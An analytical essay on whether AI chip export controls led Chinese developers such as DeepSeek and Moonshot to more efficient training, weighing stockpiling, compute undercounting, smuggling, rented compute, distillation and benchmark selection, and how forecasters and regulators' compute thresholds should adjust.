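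DeepSeek does not seem to have fallen further behind in capability. It estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best models by three to six months, while Amodei had estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek's efficiency rose faster than its competitors', as induced innovation would predict. But one estimate comes from DeepSeek and the other from a competitor, and they cover different abilities. DeepSeek could also have kept up by putting more compute into later training, which the formula does not count.

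A smaller version, V4-Flash, can be compared with DeepSeek's own earlier models. Its training used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3's, yet in DeepSeek's tests its base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. DeepSeek's training efficiency therefore rose by at least a third. The true gain could be much larger, but a gain of a third over more than a year is well within the baseline trend.

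V4 again combines other researchers' methods with DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek adopted Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that other researchers had published in 2024, because it made training faster and more stable. The company's own main innovation reduces the compute and memory needed to process long texts. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token and a tenth of the memory that V3.2 needs. This mostly saves compute when the model is running, but it can also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many trial answers during that stage.

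DeepSeek also dropped V3's limit on how many servers each token could be sent to and found another way to divide the work among its chips. The limit was therefore not a lasting source of efficiency, whether DeepSeek dropped it because its links had become faster or because its engineers had found a better way to use slow ones.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026, came close to the best American models, but its price was not as strikingly low as V3's. Taboga compares the cost of running several models on the same set of tests. K3 cost $2,437, 29 per cent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 per cent less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It was also the slowest model in the comparison and wrote about twice as many tokens as the median model. GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker Chinese model, cost only $712.

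Prices are a poor guide to training efficiency because they also depend on competition and the cost of running the model. Chip scarcity can even raise them. After K3's release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all, and a company with more demand than it can meet has little reason to charge less. K3 and GLM-5.2 came from developers under the same export controls, yet one cost more than three times as much to test as the other. Differences that large between Chinese companies would make a modest effect of scarcity very hard to see in the price of any one model.

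## Telling the three mechanisms apart in the data

Early buying, undercounting and better training methods differ in when they begin, which developers they affect, and what happens when a rule ends.

| | Response to expected rules | Gaming a measure | Induced innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the change appears | Before the rule takes effect, once companies think it likely | When legal duties begin to depend on the number, and again if its definition changes | After compute becomes scarce, often by a year or more |
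| Who shows it | Companies that would lose most from the rule and can afford to act early | Developers slightly above a threshold | Developers short of compute, then others that copy them |
| Term of the equation that moves | True *C*, or its timing | Recorded *C* only | *E* |
| If the rule ends | Buying falls while companies use up their stock | Reported figures return to the true ones | Most of the gain remains |
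| What full measurement would reveal | More chips than recent sales implied, and a normal score for the compute used | More operations than the developer reported, and a normal score for the compute used | No missing compute, and a score still above the prediction |

The last row is the most informative because it separates errors in the compute figure from real gains in efficiency. Timing is less reliable, since a developer can start efficiency research before a rule exists.

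### An illustrative example: a fourfold gap

The following example is invented. A forecaster expects a model to perform as if its developer had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it performs as if the developer had used 10²⁵. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated:

**gap = 0.79 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 0.48 log-odds**

If the forecaster had predicted a score of 50 per cent, the model would score about 62.

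One such model would be weak evidence. About one model in six is at least four times as efficient as its developer's typical model, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer and assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An average gap of that size across nine models would be much harder to attribute to chance, because it would occur only about once in 500 cases if the models varied independently. So suppose the developer's other recent models show the same gap.

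The developer may have had a stockpile. The forecaster saw that it had bought 2,500 chips like the H800 card in the past year, which would perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. But the developer had bought another 7,500 the year before because it expected a ban, and it trained the model on all 10,000. Delivery records would show the extra chips. An honest count from the developer would give 10²⁵ FLOP, and the equation predicts the score correctly with that figure.

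Alternatively, the forecaster may have relied on a count that left operations out. The developer reported 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training but omitted 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, 2.5 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data and 2 × 10²⁴ for a teacher model. A full count again gives 10²⁵ FLOP and closes the gap, provided the forecaster counts older models the same way. Leaving out a few per cent would have been enough to stay under the European threshold of 10²⁵, so avoiding it probably doesn't explain an omission this large. The developer may have wanted investors to think its training was cheap, or may simply have followed a narrow counting convention.

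If the developer really used only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it has become more efficient, but scarcity may explain little of the gain. If efficiency normally triples in a year and the forecaster fitted the equation to models a year older, the baseline trend accounts for a factor of three. That leaves a factor of 1.33, or about 0.10 of the 0.48 log-odds, that scarcity could explain. If the equation were 15 months out of date, the baseline trend would account for the whole gap.

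The equation's age also matters in the other two cases. If a full count closes the entire gap against a year-old equation, the developer has fallen behind the baseline trend.

### Explanations that are none of the three

A forecaster can also find a gap like this when nobody has stockpiled, gamed a measure or invented anything.

| Explanation | What it changes | What a forecaster may mistake it for |
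|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | True *C* exceeds an estimate from legal sales | A stockpile, or induced innovation if the forecaster trusts the legal figures |
| Computing rented abroad | True *C* exceeds an estimate from chips inside the country | A stockpile or induced innovation |
| Training on another developer's model outputs | *E* rises because the other developer has already done much of the work | Induced innovation |
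| Imitation of published methods | *E* rises, usually as part of the baseline trend | Induced innovation |
| Tests that overstate capability | The score is too high, while *C* and *E* stay the same | Induced innovation |

### Smuggled chips and rented computing

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* breaks down the compute available to Chinese companies by source. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100.

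| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A forecaster who counted only legal imports would miss about five-sixths of the total. Counting Chinese-made chips as well would still miss half, which is worth about 0.25 log-odds. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated the compute China's AI companies need for their workloads and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though its author accepts that both figures could be wrong.

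Published counts can leave out both smuggled and rented compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, a figure that excludes smuggled chips and foreign cloud computing. For legally sold A800s and H800s, CSIS counts 790,000 and ChinaTalk about 238,000, so a forecaster who switches sources could see a threefold difference in this category.

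Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal total of about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate multiplies that total by 1.55, worth 0.15 log-odds, and adding the top of the range multiplies it by only 2.3. Smuggling is therefore probably too small to produce a fourfold gap for the average Chinese developer, but one company could have much more than its share of the smuggled chips.

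Two other sources give rough checks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million similar ones. That is above Epoch's median but within its range, and SemiAnalysis's figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

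A stockpile shrinks once a ban begins, but smuggling can continue and may grow as legal supplies run short. A developer whose apparent compute keeps rising long after a ban is probably not relying on a stockpile.

Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally until the American rule of November 2026. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk rates a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, and an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, Tencent's rented chips could perform the 10²⁵ operations in the example in about eight days. A count of chips inside China would not include them.

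The total amount of compute China rents is very uncertain. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and considers the lower end more likely. The upper figure is roughly all the compute available to rent worldwide, because cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese customers use. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (ABC News, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

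Chinese companies appear to use distant data centres for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubted that they could because of delays in sending data. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that training moved steadily abroad after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's training timelines would probably suffer.

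Rented compute is easy to mistake for induced innovation because the timing can be the same. If a developer lost access to H20s in April 2025 and released a surprisingly good model a year later, the gap would match the expected delay for new training methods, but the developer might instead have trained the model on chips rented in another country.

### Other developers' models and methods

Developers can save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as the most plausible way for companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute to stay close to them, and tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute needed several-fold. Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least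 hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Distillation could therefore produce a fourfold gap by itself, especially on a narrow test.

Counting the extra operations would not reveal it. Suppose a developer trains on 100 billion tokens generated by another company's 100-billion-parameter model. Generating them takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the 2.5 × 10²⁴ in the example. The developer's saving comes mostly from the compute and research the other company put into its model.

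Epoch thinks MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained about that many tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argues that people wrongly take the resulting progress as proof that innovation can overcome export controls. Just Security likewise concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the controls, so it has an interest in this explanation.

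The argument is also much weaker for DeepSeek than for MiniMax. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would contain about 1.2 billion tokens, while Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicts that DeepSeek's use of Claude will have a negligible effect on its models. But DeepSeek may also have used other sources. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) says the company likely trained on outputs from a strong American model, but that certainty is probably impossible.

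Distillation may also matter less than it used to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says developers mostly use other models' outputs to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and the larger gains then come when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

If distillation explains a gap, the gains should be largest in the subjects that the stronger model's outputs covered. They should also shrink in later models if the developer loses access to the stronger model. Gains from a better training method would not depend on that access.

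Developers also copy each other's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

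R1's developers also had their own ideas, so that tenfold difference doesn't measure how much compute imitation saves. Epoch doubts that imitation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because companies with plenty of compute can copy methods too. MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. The gain from a published method is part of the baseline trend if every developer adopts it, but if only those short of chips find it worthwhile, scarcity has induced its adoption, though not its invention.

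### Tests that overstate capability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro with leading American models (CAISI, 2026). V4-Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included private tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4-Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a private test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

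If the leading developers' training compute grows fourfold a year and their efficiency threefold, their effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.5-fold in six months. A six-month difference due to the choice of tests could therefore account for most of a fourfold gap.

CAISI's result also weakens some of the evidence for induced innovation at DeepSeek. Amodei had put V3 seven to ten months behind, so DeepSeek's own estimate that V4-Pro trailed by three to six months suggested that the company had caught up somewhat. If V4-Pro was eight months behind, as CAISI estimated, DeepSeek had gained little or nothing.

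V4-Pro may score lower on private tests because it is better at exam questions than at long programming tasks, rather than because DeepSeek trained on the public questions. Chinese models also don't always do worse outside the usual tests. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

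### Combined mechanisms

Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable when companies start efficiency research before a ban takes effect. Suppose a company expects a ban in January 2027 and starts this research a year earlier. The work improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.4 in December 2026 and again in December 2027, doubling it overall. A researcher who compares efficiency before and after the ban will treat the first gain as part of the baseline trend and attribute only the second to scarcity. Hiring records, early papers or the dates of experiments could show when the work began.

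A threshold can lead a developer both to use less compute and to undercount what it uses. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer would need 2 × 10²⁵ to train a model with existing methods. It finds a method that needs only 1.2 × 10²⁵, then leaves 0.25 × 10²⁵ out of its count and reports 0.95 × 10²⁵. The model scores about 0.26 log-odds above the prediction for its reported compute. Counting all the compute removes 0.08 of that gap. The remaining 0.18 comes from the better method, though the baseline trend would probably have produced some of that improvement anyway.

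Scarcity may also lead a developer to rely on distillation. In that case the shortage has caused a real saving in compute, but the saving depends on someone else having a stronger model. Renting chips abroad relieves the shortage and so reduces the pressure to innovate. Chinese developers may therefore have had less reason to save compute before November 2026 than the chip controls alone would suggest, and may have more reason now.

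### Using the dates of rumours, announcements and enforcement

Researchers can use the order of events to look for decisions based on expected rules. The November 2026 rule on remote access has unusually clear dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 7 November 2026 | News that Nvidia had told cloud companies to limit their Chinese business |
| 12 November | News that Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing abroad |
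| 16 November | The government files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December | Deadline for shipments already on their way |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for data centres to get a licence for existing Chinese customers or end their access |

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule applies to data centres that provide these customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 1,000 H800 cards would reach that level.

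If companies act on expectations, their requests for overseas capacity should have risen before 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes this pattern. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity abroad, and other companies had contacted data centre operators. The companies feared that the events surrounding the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help a bill on remote access pass Congress. The report relied on three unnamed sources, so it is evidence that some companies hurried but doesn't show how much capacity they reserved.

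Induced innovation should take much longer to appear. With a delay of a year, the first more efficient models would arrive in about November 2027, or February 2028 if developers wait until they lose access.

The dates are clear, but the events were too close together for a researcher to easily separate a response to the expected rule from a response to Nvidia's own limits. Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Huang then resigned, and Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

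The main missing data are the dates, sizes and customers of rental contracts. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule, but this figure does not measure any rush of business before it. The rule requires some American companies to report monthly on the chips they send to five countries, and these reports could help if researchers could see them.

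### Comparing constrained and unconstrained developers

Researchers could test for induced innovation by comparing how fast efficiency rises among developers with and without enough chips. But unlike the 2007 export rule, the AI chip controls left no unaffected group in China. Comparing Chinese developers with American ones mixes the effect of scarcity with the effects of every other difference between the two countries.

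Two narrower comparisons might work better. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that rented a lot of compute abroad with those that did not. They could also compare Chinese developers with small Western ones that can't afford much compute. If the Chinese and Western developers improve equally fast, export controls probably have no special effect, though a compute shortage in general might have one.

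A study would need about 200 models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in efficiency, if models vary as much as those from the major developers in Mertens and colleagues' data. It would need about 17 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fourfold difference. Mertens and colleagues had only 122 models from all ten major developers, so a modest effect of scarcity could easily go unnoticed.

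Data on who has how much compute are also poor. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset of AI supercomputers covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and a computer's location does not show who uses it. Epoch AI published a tool in October 2026 that uses customs records to estimate each country's imports of AI chips, but these records don't show who uses the chips either, because developers in other countries can rent them.

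Stock-market filings are more useful. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their filings to estimate how much they spent on compute for research and for final training runs. However, the filings cover different twelve-month periods and give amounts of money, which researchers have to convert into a number of operations.

### Testing whether the effects reverse

The United States relaxed export controls on the H20 in July 2025 and on the H200 in January 2026, so researchers can test whether efficiency gains last when controls loosen. IFP (2026) estimated that the H200 change could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, with about four times the total computing power of the AI chips China could make that year.

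These changes are a weak test because chips stayed scarce. China limited H200 purchases and, as Epoch AI notes, restricted H20 imports after the United States had lifted its own ban. Companies that expected the permission to be brief also had little reason to abandon methods that save compute. A useful test would require knowing how many chips each developer received and when it could start using them.

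Relaxing chip controls cannot be used to test for gaming, because it does not change any duty to report training compute. The closest test is the end of the American reporting threshold in January 2025, which removed one reason for American developers to stay below 10²⁶ operations. But too few public models had passed that level by early 2025 for a before-and-after comparison or the bunching test.

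### Retraining and measuring electricity use

An independent team could check a claim of high efficiency by repeating the training. Researchers at the University of Virginia thought they could test DeepSeek's claims by buying H800s, rebuilding its software and looking for the claimed speed-up of about 45 times. They warned that this would be slow and expensive, but working backwards from a finished model cannot establish what hardware its developer used.

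In the fourfold example, a team that reached the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would confirm that the efficiency was real, although it would still need to subtract the baseline trend. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have undercounted its operations or omitted an important detail from its paper. The team could test for distillation by training one model with other developers' outputs and one without. A smaller replication would use less compute but could understate the saving, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save much more compute at large scale.

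To do any of this, the team would need the original training text, or a close substitute, and a record of which parts came from other models. Developers rarely publish either, even when they release the model.

Electricity use might be an easier check. At Colossus's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 10,000 chips in the stockpile example would draw about 15 megawatts, compared with less than 4 for the 2,500 the forecaster expected. A reading near 15 would suggest the developer had far more compute than the forecaster thought. It would not show whether the chips were training this model, and it would miss any computing the developer rented elsewhere.

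## Correcting a forecast for each mechanism

A forecaster whose predictions keep missing in the same direction can correct them without knowing the cause. The usual method is to shift the intercept, the constant *a* in the compute-capability equation. If a developer's recent models have all scored about 0.48 log-odds higher than predicted, the forecaster adds 0.48 to the next prediction.

Economic forecasters did the same in the 1970s. When an equation's predictions had been too high for several periods, they lowered its intercept by the average error. Lucas thought this explained why forecasts from the Wharton model, a large model of the American economy, were better than forecasts from its published equations alone would have been. He did not object, since it would be foolish to keep forecasting with an equation that does not fit new data.

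### Why a shifted intercept says little about a new policy

To describe this practice, Lucas borrowed a model from the economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which an equation's parameters follow a random walk:

**next period's intercept = this period's intercept + random step**

The best forecast under this assumption gives recent observations the most weight, so it recovers quickly after a miss. But the steps accumulate, so the typical error in the intercept keeps growing the further ahead we forecast. If a typical step is 0.1 log-odds a quarter, that error is 0.1 after one quarter, 0.28 after two years and 1.0 after 25 years. Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are compatible with "infinite variance" in the long-run results of a policy.

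The random walk also doesn't link its steps to the policy. A forecaster who has added 0.48 to the intercept will predict the same score for a given amount of compute whether the government keeps, tightens or lifts its chip controls. Yet that choice would affect a stockpile, an undercount and a better training method differently.

Lucas proposed treating a model's parameters as a function of the policy rule and estimating that function from how people responded to earlier rules. For chips, this function would give the number companies buy under each set of export controls.

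### Forecasting for a stated policy path

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, carry out part of such a forecast. They predict the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that an agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that its growth rate is proportional to that of compute:

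**future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)**

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents are forecast to complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

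Their website lets users enter other compute paths. A forecaster could enter one for each possible export policy, but would first have to work out how much compute companies would have under it. That requires a specific assumption, such as "Nvidia ships no H200s to China before 2029 and the United States enforces its remote-access rule". It also requires an estimate of the stock of chips, because yearly sales leave out earlier purchases:

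**usable chips = last year's chips − retired chips + deliveries + change in rented chips**

Data-centre capacity is one measure of the stock. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and expected "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Early buying would not distort this figure the way it distorts sales, but some of the capacity is used to run products, not to train models.

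The forecast should have a wider range when the government improvises, because neither companies nor forecasters then know what the rule will be. Suppose that under a stable, published rule a developer would have between 6,000 and 8,000 usable chips in two years. If efficiency stays the same, the forecasts at the two ends of that range differ by 0.10 log-odds. If policy could change at any time, the developer might hoard chips or lose its supplier, so the range might be 2,500 to 10,000 chips, and the difference would be 0.48 log-odds. A separate forecast for each policy, with a probability for each, is then better than averaging them into a number of chips that no policy would produce.

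### Checking the compute count

If a developer may be gaming a threshold, the forecaster should count the compute from every stage of training, using the same rules for old and new models, and compare the total with an independent estimate. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute and suggest checking whether they agree. One uses the number of parameters and the amount of training text, and the other uses the number of chips and how long they ran.

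For DeepSeek-V3, the first method gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours. At their maximum speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, its chips could have performed 10²⁵ operations in that time. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at a third of that speed, which is plausible. But both estimates rely on information from DeepSeek. A developer that wanted to hide a stage of training could leave out both its operations and its chip-hours, and the two methods would still agree. Erben and colleagues therefore also discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

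Outside estimates of the same model's compute can differ by a factor of about 60. Mertens and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while Epoch AI puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimated how much compute similarly efficient models would have needed to match GPT-4.5's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 per cent range, from 1.1 to 5.0, includes a fourfold gap.

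Estimates of this kind also cannot show whether a model is unusually efficient, because they assume that it isn't. With the larger figure, GPT-4.5 looks much less efficient for its developer and period than Meta's Llama 2 70B does, by 1.3 log-odds. Epoch's figure would lower the prediction for GPT-4.5 by 1.4 log-odds, which would remove the whole difference. For the same reason, a developer that had simply found a better training method would appear to have hidden compute. A forecaster looking for gaming needs compute estimates based on chips, electricity or the training text.

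Forecasters can also use several indicators. Manheim recommends combining measures, even if some are individually worse, because they often reward different behaviour and so are harder to game together. He also suggests imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it, and choosing some measures only after people have acted. Regulators may find the last suggestion hard to follow because it can seem unfair, but forecasters don't penalise anyone, so they can write new tests after a developer has released its model.

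Another study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly. It combines results from tests such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval (a programming test) into one score, and compares this with the score of a reference model that regulators choose. This would identify a capable model even if its reported compute were low. But the tests are public, so developers can train for them.

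Mertens and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5. The gap in efficiency between a developer's 90th- and 10th-percentile models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Combining several tests reduces the effect of targeting any one of them, but private tests are a better safeguard.

### Letting efficiency vary

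To allow for induced innovation, a forecaster can let efficiency grow at different rates for developers with and without enough chips:

**log-odds = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*) + *g* · *t* + *h* · *t* · *S***

Here *t* is time in years and *g* is the baseline trend. *S* is 1 for a developer short of chips and 0 for others, so *h* is the extra yearly gain from scarcity. *h* may be negative, because a shortage also leaves researchers with less compute for experiments.

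Whitfill and colleagues effectively assume that *h* is negative. In their main model, efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, and they estimate that efficiency has risen about 3.5-fold a year. A developer whose experimental compute grew at half the usual rate would improve its efficiency only 1.9-fold a year, and would be 3.5-fold behind after two years. They acknowledge that the assumption is disputable, and in an appendix they let researchers' labour contribute too. But someone who used the main model to forecast Chinese capabilities would rule out induced innovation before looking at any data.

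The baseline is also uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, which they estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, which compound to ninefold and 3,600-fold over two years.

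Some gains also run out. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI made this gain without any export control limiting its chip supply, so regulation doesn't explain it.

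Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, later training would grow from 1 per cent of the size of pre-training to match it in eight months. Further increases would then cost about as much as scaling up the whole training run, so a forecaster should not expect another tenfold saving from the same source.

One way to limit extrapolation is to assume that the extra gain from scarcity halves each year. If it is 0.10 log-odds in the first year, it adds 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third, and the total never exceeds 0.20, equivalent to 1.8 times the compute. If the gain instead stayed at 0.10 each year, the total would reach 0.50 after five years, equivalent to 4.3 times the compute. Both the halving and the constant gain are guesses.

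### The fourfold gap two years later

In the earlier invented example, a model performed as if its developer had used 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the expected 2.5 × 10²⁴. The forecast for the developer's model two years later depends on the diagnosis. The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- The equation was up to date, so the baseline trend explains none of the gap.
- Efficiency then triples every year for all developers, and the slope stays at 0.79.
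- If the developer had a stockpile, those 7,500 chips are out of service after two years, and new deliveries only replace its other 2,500.
- If it undercounted, it still uses 10²⁵ FLOP.
- If it had found a better training method, it stays four times as efficient as the baseline but gains no further advantage.

| Diagnosis | True compute in two years (FLOP) | Efficiency relative to the baseline | Score in two years |
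|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 68% |
| Undercount | 10²⁵ | 1 | 77% |
| Better training method | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 77% |

A forecaster who shifts the intercept by 0.48 and enters 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP will predict 77 per cent in all three cases. That is nine points too high if the developer had a stockpile. A forecaster who mistakes a developer's better method for a stockpile will predict nine points too low.

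A forecaster who confuses an undercount with a better method will still make the same prediction for this developer, as long as it keeps omitting the same share of its operations. But the forecaster will be wrong about its competitors. A competitor with 10²⁵ FLOP and ordinary efficiency would score 77 per cent, or 85 if it copied a method that made it four times as efficient. If the developer had only undercounted, there would be no method to copy, and the competitor would still score 77.

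The forecaster can also count the same gain twice. Suppose the developer undercounted its compute, and the forecaster treated the missing compute as a fourfold gain in efficiency. A new law then makes the developer report all 10²⁵ FLOP. If the forecaster enters the new figure but keeps the efficiency factor, the prediction rises to 85 per cent, although the model will still score 77.

The same error can occur after a real gain. If every developer copies the better method, the next estimate of the baseline trend will include the gain. A forecaster who still multiplies this developer's efficiency by four will again predict 85 per cent.

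An out-of-date equation causes a similar problem. If the equation was a year old, the baseline trend explained a factor of three out of the factor of four, and the developer was only 1.33 times as efficient as expected. A forecaster who keeps the factor of four and also adds three years of baseline growth from the equation's date counts the first year twice, and will predict 83 per cent instead of 77.

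### Thresholds that move

Legislators who set compute thresholds must also predict how compute and efficiency will change, and current proposals would move the thresholds in opposite directions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that is meant to rise so that it covers only a few systems. *The Closing Window* argues that a training threshold must fall as efficiency improves, because developers will be able to build dangerous models with less compute.

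The two approaches soon produce very different thresholds. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the compute in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that grew at the same rate would reach 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that tracked a fixed level of capability would instead fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, about 190 times lower than the first.

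The case for raising thresholds is that a fixed one covers more models every year. Epoch's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with 61 by 2030 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. The scenarios differ in investment and the number of models, but they don't account for developers changing their plans because of a threshold.

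Kumar and Manning considered a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady. Epoch's database already defines "frontier" models in relative terms, as those that ranked in the top five by training compute at release.

A relative threshold can miss efficient developers. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models and gives numerical estimates for 25. The largest estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. A threshold at a tenth of that would cover only six of the 25 and would be nearly five times the compute that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro in 2026.

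*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before, and using capability tests to decide by how much. This would work well if the developer had become more efficient. But if the developer had undercounted its compute, the regulator would lower the threshold even though building such a model took as much compute as before.

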